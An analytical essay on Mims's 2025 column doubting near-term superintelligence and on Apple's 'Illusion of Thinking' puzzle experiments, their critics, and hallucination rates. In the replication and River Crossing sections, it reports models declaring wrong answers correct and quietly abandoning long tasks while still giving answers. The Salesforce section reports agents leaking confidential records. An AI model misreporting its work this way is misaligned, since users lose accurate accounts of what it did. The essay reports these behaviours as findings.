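# Christopher Mims's June 2025 column against near-term superintelligence

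## What the column argued and on what evidence

Christopher Mims, the technology columnist of the *Wall Street Journal*, published "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon" online on June 13, 2025, and the newspaper printed it the next day. Mims disputed public predictions by the heads of the largest AI companies that they would soon build machines smarter than people. The column's main evidence was a new Apple paper, "The Illusion of Thinking", which found that leading AI systems fail completely at logic puzzles once the puzzles grow past a certain size. Bownds (2025), in *AI ‘The Illusion of Thinking’*, copied the column's text onto a blog, and Mind Matters' *Is tech hype starting to get deflated?* described the column as a rare case of serious pushback from the traditional press.

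*Superintelligence* means, in Mims's words, "an AI smarter than we are". *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a lower bar. It means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on *large language models*, which learn to predict text one *token* (a short word or a piece of one) at a time. A *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o1 or o3, is a language model with extra training that gets it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A model *hallucinates* when it states something false as fact.

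### The predictions Mims was answering

Three days before the column appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote, "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence." Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument about the essay on social media. Altman gave no year for superintelligence, but he dated some smaller predictions: systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and robots able to do tasks in the real world perhaps in 2027.

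Mims quoted the central sentence of Altman's essay accurately but represented the rest less accurately. He wrote that Altman declares superintelligence will lead to "a new social contract". In the essay, Altman wrote that people "probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once", and that gradual changes would add up to something big over a few decades. Mims also wrote that Altman thought anyone willing to "plug in" to AI through a brain-computer interface would find their life profoundly altered. Altman wrote that some people will probably plug in, while many others will choose to live much as before. These differences don't affect the claim in dispute, but a reader who knew the essay only through the column would think Altman expected more abrupt change in the 2030s than he described.

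Mims gave less space to the other company leaders. He wrote that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google had all recently insisted AI would "change the very fabric of society". He did not quote Amodei or Hassabis, and a claim that AI will change society is much weaker than a claim that superintelligence is close. Mims also discussed Meta, which had confirmed that it was spending $14 billion to bring in a new leader for its AI work because Mark Zuckerberg hoped to build superintelligence. He noted that Meta's own chief AI scientist was famously dismissive of such talk. Fortune reported that same month that Altman was saying Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million to poach staff.

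Mims opened by saying that heralding superintelligence had become "a primary requirement for being a leader in AI", which suggests a motive for predicting it. In the column, Josh Wolfe, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Lux Capital, raised a similar suspicion about Apple, that it was complaining because it had no leading model of its own. But he thought Apple's paper was better read as "an empirical observation". The predictions of superintelligence should be treated the same way, because the incentives of the people making them don't settle whether they are right.

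### From puzzles to a forecast

Mims argued, without setting out the steps formally, that reasoning models must be following piecemeal rules and not reasoning, because they fail at puzzles. If so, he argued, predictions of imminent superintelligence have no foundation, and the danger to worry about is therefore that people will trust AI too much.

For the first step of his argument, Mims relied on Apple's phrase "complete accuracy collapse". He added that a precocious child could solve the puzzles with a little instruction, while the models could not follow the same instruction when given it.

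The second step is a claim about mechanism. Mims described an implication of the research, that AI systems are not thinking but assembling "a kind of spaghetti of simple rules" to cover the situations in their training data. A wrong answer on a puzzle cannot establish this by itself, because it shows that a system failed but not how it was working internally. Mims had made the case about mechanism seven weeks earlier, in his April 25, 2025 column *We Now Know How AI ‘Thinks’* (Mims, 2025). That column reported research suggesting that language models learn huge "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, where people would build a mental model of how something works.

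The best experiment in that earlier column came from Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, and colleagues. They trained an AI on millions of turn-by-turn driving directions for Manhattan, and it learned to give usable routes between any two points with 99% accuracy. But the map they reconstructed from its directions was nonsense, with routes that jumped over Central Park or ran diagonally for many blocks. When they closed just 1% of the streets, forcing detours, its performance fell sharply. This is good evidence that a system can look competent without a coherent picture of its subject, and that the flaw shows up when conditions change. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because Vafa's system learned from driving directions, while a reasoning model learns from a vast range of text and is then trained further in working through problems. Mims also acknowledged that many AI engineers believe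 their models contain world models.

Even if present systems are bundles of shortcuts, the company leaders were talking about future systems. To draw a conclusion about timing, Mims needed the further premise that those systems will share the flaw or that fixing it will take a long time. Two quotations in the column come close to supplying that premise. Jorge Ortiz, an engineering professor at Rutgers, said it was "probably false" that reasoning and intelligence come with greater scale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, had argued that reasoning models were a dead end. But Ortiz's remark is about making models bigger, and reasoning models already rely on something besides size, the extra training on chains of intermediate steps. Mims never stated the premise outright, and the claim about when superintelligence will or won't arrive appears only in the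 headline.

Mims stated the last step, about trust, most plainly, writing that one of the biggest dangers of AI is "that we overestimate its abilities". The examples were using AI to restructure the US government, make militaries more lethal and educate children. Mims also worried that companies and governments were making plans and investments based on the industry's pronouncements. Ortiz gave an everyday example, advising people to do their taxes with something like TurboTax rather than ChatGPT.

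This conclusion hardly depends on the argument before it. People can rely on AI more than is wise whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty, because current systems make mistakes that their users miss. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cited a public tracker that by June 2026 had counted 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, about when Mims was writing. In one of them, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases. The rise may have more to do with how many lawyers use AI than with how often AI errs, but the cases are still failures of the kind of reliance Mims warned about.

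### The Salesforce study and Apple's earlier work

Besides Apple's paper, Mims cited a study from the research arm of Salesforce, the business software company, for its conclusion that there was "a significant gap" between what language models could do and what businesses needed. The study, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), contains many figures, but the column includes none of them.

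They built two imaginary companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, and filled their customer databases with more than 80,000 synthetic records. Then they gave AI agents (models that can act through software tools) 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and price quotation. An agent might have to route a support case to the right queue, or spot a product bundle that broke company policy. In the simpler version, the agent received the whole request at once. In the harder version, another language model played a customer who revealed the details gradually, so the agent had to ask for what it needed.

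The headline results, about 58% success in a single exchange and 35% over several, are both scores of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they come from different halves of the test. Between single and multiple exchanges, its success rate fell from 58% to 30% at the consumer company and from 54% to 35% at the business-facing one. It completed 83% to 90% of tasks that required following a set workflow in a single exchange, but only about 35% of tasks that required finding and interpreting text. In nine of the 20 failures that the researchers examined from the longer conversations, it had not asked for all the information it needed. The agents almost never refused requests for confidential information unless they were told to refuse them.

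So the gap was real in May 2025, but it may not help the argument, because Huang and colleagues also found that reasoning models did markedly better than the others. At the business-facing company, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completed 47.5% of tasks in a single exchange, while its ordinary model GPT-4o completed 26.7%. On average across all the skills, reasoning models also beat their non-reasoning or lighter counterparts at the consumer company and in the longer conversations. Mims had introduced the Salesforce and Apple work together as experiments showing that reasoning models are "in some cases worse" than plain chatbots. That is true of some of Apple's puzzles, but the overall result at Salesforce was the reverse. The scores are also old, as Google has gone from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 since then.

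Mims also mentioned that the Apple paper built on earlier work by many of the same engineers, but he didn't name that work. He probably meant *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 paper in which Apple researchers changed the names and numbers in grade-school arithmetic problems or added irrelevant remarks. The models' accuracy dropped. This bears more directly on Mims's second step than the puzzles do. A system that understands how a problem works should do just as well with different numbers of similar size, while one that has matched the problem to something familiar may well make mistakes. Again, though, this is evidence about the models available at the time.

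### Hallucinations

Mims wrote that "the newest reasoning models actually hallucinate more than their predecessors," but gave no source or figure. The claim was correct, and OpenAI (2025) had published the numbers on April 16 in the safety report for its models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated twice as often as the older o1, and the smaller o4-mini three times as often. The table lists these figures with later ones.

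| Published | Test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | PersonQA (facts about people) | o1 16%, o3 33%, o4-mini 48% |
| April 2025 | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | o1 44%, o3 51%, o4-mini 79% |
| August 2025 | SimpleQA, no web access | GPT-4o 52%, o3 46%, GPT-5 thinking 40% |
| August 2025 | Claims in typical ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing | GPT-4o 12.9%, o3 12.7%, GPT-5 thinking 4.5% |
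| June 2026 | AA-Omniscience | GLM-5.2 28%, Claude Opus 4.8 36%, Claude Fable 5 48%, GPT-5.5 86% |
| November 2026 | AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon 4.2% |

The April figures are less damning than they look, because o3 also answered more PersonQA questions correctly than o1 did, 59% against 47%. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. The arithmetic supports this. If both rates are shares of all the questions, as seems likely, o1 gave no answer to about 37 questions in a hundred and o3 to about 8. Those 29 extra attempts produced 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. That is a worse result for anyone who has to rely on the output, but guessing too readily is a different fault from being unable to reason. And o1, which hallucinated less, was also a reasoning model.

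The trend did not last. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published eight weeks after the column, reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate 65% below o3's when both could browse the web. The underlying percentages are in the report's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. An AI grader checked the answers, and human checkers agreed with it three times out of four. Without web access, the hallucination rate on short factual questions fell only slightly, from 46% to 40%, so a good part of the gain may depend on models looking things up.

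The 2026 figures come from a different kind of test, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and can't be compared with the earlier ones. arrowtsx (2026) explained in *Bigger models are not the way* that the rate covers only questions a model could not answer correctly, and measures how often it made something up instead of admitting ignorance. GPT-5.5's 86% therefore does not mean that 86% of its answers were false. Voss reported that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was at 4.2%, the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, likewise described it as the model least likely to hallucinate. Recent models' rates vary so widely on this test that it is hard to argue either that hallucination simply gets worse as reasoning models advance or that the problem is solved.

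### The claim that progress was slowing

As his remaining evidence, Mims said in a single sentence that new models were improving more slowly than they used to, except at coding and mathematics. He cited no study, test or expert to support this.

Mims had made a broader version of this claim a year earlier. *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam* (Mims, May 31, 2024) said that the rate of improvement was slowing, with no exception for any subject. It gave as reasons that companies had already trained their models on more or less the whole internet, and that the best models were converging on similar test scores. It also cited Marcus, who suggested that core capabilities had either reached a plateau or slowed. In April 2025 Mims wrote more cautiously that performance "might be plateauing". By June his claim no longer covered coding and mathematics. These are large exceptions, and they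 are subjects in which reasoning models are strongest.

The Salesforce study offers a rough check on progress outside coding and mathematics. It tested models on customer service and sales tasks, which are mostly neither, though some involved database queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from spring 2025, scored about twice as high as GPT-4o, from spring 2024. Two models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, but this comparison, from a study Mims cited, does not look like a slowdown.

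### What Mims conceded

The column is less one-sided than its headline. Mims called generative AI useful in specific applications and "a boon to worker productivity". He included an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the company's reasoning methods were already laying the foundation for agents that use tools and solve harder problems. Wolfe said the systems would generate value for users whether or not they could reason. Mims wrote that even the critics were quick to add that "the march toward more-capable AI continues".

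Two of the concessions go further and allow that researchers might overcome the limits. Ortiz thought that exposing the limits could help them do so, perhaps by training models with feedback on each step of their work, giving them more resources for harder problems, and getting them to make better use of conventional software. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies the practical uses of AI, said that new approaches were appearing all the time, and that it would be no surprise if developers got past these limits "in practice in the near future".

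If the puzzle failures might disappear in the near future, as Mollick's remark suggests, they give little reason to think superintelligence is far off. One could accept everything Mollick said and still doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, since models might get past these limits and run into others. But that doubt would rest on the other limits, which Mims did not identify.

Mims did not say how long he meant by "anytime soon", so nobody can score the forecast exactly. (Altman's "close" has the same problem.) A reader who takes it to mean a year could have checked the forecast in June 2026, while one who takes it to mean a decade must wait until 2035. An older column included a more specific prediction. In December 2016, according to Electronic Design's *Columnist suggests AI spring may last a while* (2016), Mims dismissed fears of an AI takeover by citing Andrew Ng, then chief scientist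 of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mims also quoted a data scientist, Angela Bassa, who thought the "AI summer" was ten years away, which would put it in December 2026.

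## How Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles

The "complete accuracy collapse" that Mims reported comes from an experiment by six Apple researchers, who gave AI models four well-known puzzles and made each one bigger until the models failed. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran it for *The Illusion of Thinking* to find out what a reasoning model gains from the long text it writes before answering, and whether the gain lasts as problems get harder.

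### Why they used puzzles

AI companies usually advertise reasoning models with scores on mathematics and programming tests. Those scores are hard to interpret because a model's training data may contain the questions or close copies of them, a problem researchers call *contamination*.

Shojaee and colleagues found signs of training-data contamination when they compared models on three sets of mathematics problems. On MATH-500, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models when both could use the same number of tokens. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 contest. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, while the models scored lower. This suggests that some of the 2024 questions were in the training data, rather than that the 2025 questions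 were harder and rewarded reasoning more.

An experimenter can make a puzzle harder by adding a disk or a block without changing the rules. The prompt contains every rule a solver needs, and a program can check each move as well as the final answer. Puzzles also make it less likely that a model has memorised the exact answer, though they don't remove contamination altogether. Standard solutions to all four probably appear in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged.

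### The four puzzles

The *Tower of Hanoi* has three pegs, with N disks stacked on the left peg and the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the right peg, moving one top disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

The largest disk can cross only when all the others are out of its way on the middle peg. So the solver moves the top N − 1 disks to the middle, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Moving N − 1 disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so the same rule applies again, all the way down to a single disk. For three disks it gives seven moves:

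1. small disk, left to right
2. medium disk, left to middle
3. small disk, right to middle
4. large disk, left to right
5. small disk, middle to left
6. medium disk, middle to right
7. small disk, left to right

If T(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, the rule gives T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. The values are 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, or 2^N − 1 for N disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 7 disks need 127, 8 need 255, and 10 need 1,023.

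In *Checker Jumping*, N red checkers and N blue checkers face each other in a row, with one empty space between them, and the colours have to swap sides. A checker can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty space or by jumping over one checker of the other colour to reach it. The minimum is (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Every red checker has to get past every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps, and covering the remaining distance takes 2N slides. Four checkers of each colour need 16 jumps and 8 slides, or 24 moves.

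*River Crossing* starts with N actors and their N agents on one bank. The boat holds two people, or three when there are more than three pairs, and somebody has to row it back each time. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Two pairs can cross in 5 trips, while three pairs need 11.

In *Blocks World*, the solver takes apart two stacks of lettered blocks and rebuilds them as a single stack in a set order, again moving only top blocks. The number of moves required grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks.

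### How the test worked

Shojaee and colleagues compared models that differ in little except their thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with thinking on or off. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a reasoning model, R1, and an ordinary model, V3, built on the same base. The researchers also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, but OpenAI doesn't reveal that model's thinking text, so they could study only its answers and how many tokens it used. They collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response.

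A model had to answer with a complete list of moves and could not write a program to produce it. Under the prompt, it also had to write out the full list whenever it considered a possible solution in its thinking. A simulator then played the moves in order. For the Tower of Hanoi, it checked that each move took the top disk from a real peg and did not place it on a smaller disk. One illegal move made the whole answer fail, but a solution with more moves than necessary could still pass. Critics later objected that models are likely to make mistakes in long lists of moves however well they reason.

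### Where the models failed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored about zero, although the reasoning models could solve larger puzzles before failing. The pattern was the same when the researchers gave both kinds equal token budgets and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

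The size at which accuracy reached about zero varied a great deal between puzzles:

| Puzzle | Approximate size at collapse | Fewest moves at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

In Blocks World, both kinds of model had collapsed by 30 blocks.

With thinking on, Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. Marcus pointed out in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that its accuracy was below 80% at seven disks and that it almost never solved eight. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better at eight disks, solving 18.2% of its attempts, but it solved none at nine.

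A model that can write 31 correct moves in one puzzle cannot write 11 in another, which is odd. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarcer on the web, so the models' training data included fewer of them. They did not test this, but it would explain why the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model. They conceded that it is difficult to tell which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data, and said they mainly used size to compare results within one puzzle.

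The models also went wrong well before the end of their answers. With eight disks, the first illegal move usually came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The opening moves can't have been harder, because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten. A solver applying the recursive rule consistently would have got at least as far with twelve disks as with ten.

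As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more thinking text. Close to the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though most responses were far below the token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how far this kind of reasoning can scale. But the token counts don't show why the models stopped sooner, because a model that stops early on a long task it could continue would produce the same curve as one that can't continue.

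The researchers also examined Claude's thinking text. On easy puzzles, Claude often reached the right answer early and kept going. In one two-disk example, it wrote the correct three moves and then went over them six more times. On medium puzzles, it tended to try wrong answers first and find the right one late. On puzzles beyond the point where accuracy collapsed, no correct solution appeared anywhere in the text.

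A printed example from River Crossing is more damaging than the long Hanoi failures. Claude was solving the two-pair version, which takes five trips. It rejected legal moves as violations, then missed a real violation when its third trip left an actor with the other actor's agent. It then declared its wrong answer correct. The prompt already contained a valid solution to the two-pair puzzle to illustrate the answer format. One example can't show how often this happened, but a five-move answer is too short for its length to explain the mistake.

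### Supplying the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues then added the solving procedure to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, written in pseudocode, a plain outline of a computer program. They expected accuracy to rise, because following a solution should take far less work than finding one. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus in a message that this was why the paper was about more than solving puzzles. The model had the algorithm, and "all it has to do is follow the steps". Mirzadeh said the researchers were arguing that the process they saw in the models' thinking was "not logical and intelligent". They were not arguing that people have no limits, or that models lack intelligence because they have limits.

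The test does narrow down the cause of the Hanoi failure. If a model fails just as often when it is given the method, then not knowing the method can't be the main problem. The trouble must lie largely in *execution* (carrying out the steps without a slip) and less in *planning* (working out which steps to take). The test doesn't settle whether poor execution amounts to poor reasoning.

The Checker Jumping half of the test is harder to interpret. The procedure in its prompt was to try each legal move in turn and back out of dead ends, so a model following it faithfully would still have had to search for the solution. A failure could come from the search as easily as from careless execution.

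Shojaee and colleagues stated three limitations of the study. The puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning and may not represent problems that are messier or depend on knowledge. The researchers used most of the closed models through the companies' interfaces, so they could not examine what happened inside them. Their method also relies on a simulator that can check every step perfectly, which is not possible in less structured subjects.

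### How accurately Mims reported it

Most of what Mims wrote about the experiment was correct. He wrote that reasoning models sometimes do worse than ordinary chatbots, which is true of the small puzzles. In the text that Bownds reposted, Mims also wrote that "all systems fail at more complex tasks", which is true if he meant the large versions of these puzzles.

Mims left out the medium-sized puzzles, where the reasoning models outperform ordinary models. Shojaee and colleagues listed this result in their abstract, between the two that Mims did report. InfoQ's *Apple's Illusion of Thinking Paper Explores Limits of Large Reasoning Models*, published in July 2025, covered all three and also mentioned the study's limitations, which Mims did not. The extra thinking let models solve medium-sized puzzles that their ordinary counterparts could not, and that is the best evidence in the paper that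 it does something useful. Without that result, a reader of the column would conclude that thinking at length makes a model worse on easy problems and makes no difference on hard ones.

In two other sentences, Mims claimed more than the experiment showed. He wrote that the researchers found "little evidence" of reasoning "anywhere close to the level their makers claim", but they had not tested any company's claim. They concluded that the models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise, which is a serious finding but a different one. Mims also wrote that when people give the models instruction, "they can't follow it". The experiment showed only that instruction didn't help. Models given the algorithm still solved smaller versions of the puzzles, as they had without it, and the researchers tested this on only two of the four puzzles.

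The phrase "fundamental limitations" was a fair quotation in June 2025. InfoQ quoted this sentence from the paper's conclusion: "Our findings reveal fundamental limitations in current models". Shojaee and colleagues changed the phrase there to "several strengths and limitations" in the revised version, but kept "fundamental limitations" elsewhere.

### Could a precocious child solve them?

Mims wrote that a precocious child could solve the Tower of Hanoi with only "a little instruction", but he didn't say how many disks he meant. The three-disk puzzle takes at least seven moves, and the models can solve it too. Claude's accuracy collapsed at eight disks, which take at least 255 moves.

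The child does need only a little instruction. On every other turn, the child moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between makes the only other legal move. This works for any number of disks if the first move goes the right way. At two seconds a move, eight disks would take eight and a half minutes, and ten would take 34. The child mostly needs patience, and Marcus's own version of the claim was that "a bright (and patient) seven-year-old can do it" with practice. The child would also see the disks, while the models had to keep track of them in text. A closer human equivalent would be writing down all 255 moves for eight disks without touching one, where a single mistake fails the whole attempt.

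People without that instruction do less well than Mims's remark suggests. Wunsch, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *No Interrelation of Motor Planning and Executive Functions across Young Ages*, gave children and university students ten Tower of Hanoi problems with four or five disks, each solvable in 7 to 31 moves. On average, seven-year-olds solved 42% of them, ten-year-olds 57% and the students 66%. These scores aren't directly comparable with Claude's near-perfect record at five disks, because the problems began from various arrangements and the experimenters stopped anyone who used more than twice the minimum number of moves or made no move for 90 seconds. Still, the university students failed about a third of these problems, so it is hard to regard eight disks as easy.

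Mims has a stronger case with River Crossing, where three pairs need only 11 trips and solving the puzzle takes little patience. A version with three men and their sisters appears in a medieval Latin collection whose title means *Problems to Sharpen the Young*, though this doesn't show how many young people solved it.

Marcus conceded that many people, though not all, make mistakes with eight disks. But he replied that this is why people invented computers and calculators, and that AGI should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability. He added that people often fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't limit a system with gigabytes of it. Reliability is a reasonable demand for a system that people will trust with long, exact calculations. But this standard differs from Mims's, because a model can be worse than a simple program at the Tower of Hanoi without being worse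 than a child.

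## Whether the puzzles measured reasoning or the length of answers

Critics began attacking Apple's method within days. The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, is dated June 10, 2025, three days before Mims's column appeared. Anthropic's model Claude Opus, listed as first author under the name "C. Opus", wrote most of it. The second author was Alex Lawsen of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Opus and Lawsen (2025) argued that Apple's puzzles had tested how much text a model can output, and that some of them had no solution.

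Lawsen had meant it as a joke, and according to The Decoder he said it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quoted Lawsen's explanation of why nobody noticed. A working researcher had told Lawsen that conference reviewers regularly receive papers of about that quality. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, emphasized this. But Kellogg also pointed out that the joke contained real objections. Apple's researchers replied to these and others in an appendix to their revised paper and dropped some of their puzzles.

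### Did the models run out of room?

The Claude and DeepSeek models had a 64,000-token limit, which is too short for the full list of Hanoi moves once the puzzle has enough disks. Opus and Lawsen first put that point at seven or eight disks, just where accuracy collapsed. They allowed five tokens per move and squared the number of moves, assuming that a model had to print the whole list again at every step. Apple's prompt doesn't require that. Their formula also gives about 81,000 tokens for seven disks, which is over the limit, yet Claude could solve seven disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, later gave models only 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks, and no answer was cut off.

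Lawsen's corrected version allows about 10 tokens per move and drops the squaring. Twelve disks then take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the allowance, but 13 take about 82,000, which doesn't. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) also puts the limit at 13 disks, or somewhat fewer once the thinking text has used part of the allowance. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain the collapse, as Marcus argued in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He agreed, though, that Apple should have dealt with the longest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks.

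The corrected comment acknowledges that the collapse came too early for the limit to explain it, and argues that the models chose to stop. In one replication, a model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reran the Hanoi test and found similar behavior. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task was too long to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then list the wrong moves without working through it. Chan suspected that the model did this because its training rewards writing code and rarely rewards carrying out hundreds of steps by hand.

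This would explain two of Apple's odder results. If the model had stopped working through the largest puzzles, its thinking text would get shorter on them. And if Claude wasn't working carefully with either ten or twelve disks, it would be less surprising that its first error came sooner with twelve.

Apple replied that the first error comes early, near move 40 of 255 for eight disks. This is a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of room for their answers, but a weaker one to the claim that they stopped working through the moves, since a model that lists moves without working them out will also go wrong early. However, Chan saw this behaviour from nine disks upward, and Claude was already failing almost every time at eight.

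To test whether the puzzles measured reasoning or answer length, two teams asked for shorter answers. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the model had just reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and the success rate still fell at about eight. When two copies of the model took turns, the pair struggled with four or more disks, mostly because they moved disks back and forth within the rules.

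Su and colleagues went further and asked the model for one move at a time. Their software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the model didn't have to keep track of the disks. It did worse than when it wrote the whole solution at once, and it often got stuck in loops. They ran each test only once, apparently with thinking switched off. Picking up a puzzle halfway through is also a somewhat different task from continuing a list the model wrote itself. Still, each result makes it unlikely that long answers were the main obstacle at eight disks.

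### Puzzles with no solution

The critics were plainly right about River Crossing. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave the rule that a boat with k seats can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across when k is two or three, and any number of pairs when k is four. Apple's boat never had more than three seats, so it could take at most five pairs across. Apple still posed puzzles with six or more pairs and counted it as a failure when the models didn't solve them.

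Shojaee and colleagues withdrew those cases. They described the problem mildly, writing that the puzzle's dynamics "shift considerably" from six pairs. They defended their result by saying that the models had already failed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips with a two-seat boat. That is correct, and the impossible puzzles did not affect the size at which accuracy collapsed.

Opus and Lawsen overstated their case against Apple when they wrote that it had marked models down for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible. Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini several solvable versions without letting it run code, including one with five pairs and a three-seat boat. It solved only the trivial ones and sometimes declared the others "logically impossible". A model that makes this mistake should get little credit for calling an unsolvable puzzle impossible.

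When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a four-seat boat. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, over and over, without separating anyone from their own agent. The solution takes 197 trips, but there is nothing to work out after the first two. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-seat boat, a far shorter puzzle with few solutions.

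The same experiment also weakens Apple's defence. Gemini had little difficulty with the two-seat boat. If those tests included three pairs, as seems likely, Gemini solved the puzzle that the models Apple tested could not.

Chan criticized the paper but found better evidence for Apple's side than Apple did. Models did much better on the three-pair puzzle when it was about "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", the usual names, than when it was about actors and agents. A solver that had worked the puzzle out from its rules should do equally well whatever the characters are called. Sometimes a model gave the right answer even though its thinking text had never reached it, which suggests that it had memorized the solution. Solutions for three pairs are easy to find on the web, so Apple's guess that such examples were scarce looks wrong. Chan's evidence comes closer to supporting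 Mims's claim about shortcuts than anything in the accuracy curves.

### Writing a program instead

Opus and Lawsen also tested the Tower of Hanoi with a different form of answer. They asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. They reported "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. They didn't say how many attempts they made, and they acknowledged in a footnote that they couldn't afford enough for a sound statistical sample.

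More attempts would not have helped much, because a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. This was part of Apple's reason for barring tools. Shojaee and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could understand a problem and follow its logic, and a model can reproduce a familiar program without doing either. They compared the test to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand even though software could do it. Marcus drew the same comparison, and took the models' success with code as support for his view that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Chan replied that people use tools too, and that it makes more sense to judge the whole system than the language model alone.

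Both positions are reasonable, depending on the question. Barring tools makes sense for testing what a model's thinking text contributes. It is a strange restriction for a forecast about superintelligence, because companies sell models with tools and will presumably continue to.

Khan and colleagues had a better example than the Hanoi program. With access to Python, o4-mini wrote a program to search through the possible crossings and solved the five-pair puzzle it had failed without Python. On a puzzle with 20 pairs and four seats, it simulated its first method, found that it failed, and replaced it with one that worked. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same tools, submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error. These individual conversations can't show how often either result occurs, but o4-mini's recovery is hard to describe as copying a known program.

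### Small errors over many moves

A long answer can also fail because even a model that gets nearly every move right has many chances to make a mistake. If it makes each move correctly with independent probability p, its chance of making T moves without a mistake is p^T. The table shows this probability for the Tower of Hanoi.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
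| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | over 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |

Khan and colleagues complained that Apple never compared its results with a curve of this kind. Claude's results don't fit such a curve, which is awkward for the critics. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so with a constant error rate the success rate at eight should be roughly the square of the rate at seven. A model that solves 75% of seven-disk puzzles should solve about 56% of eight-disk ones, and one that solves 50% should solve 25%. Claude fell from somewhere under 80% to almost nothing, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle, and the formula doesn't explain why. DeepSeek-R1 fits better. Its 18.2% success rate at eight disks implies about 3% at nine, so it is unsurprising that it had no successes there in 25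 or fewer attempts.

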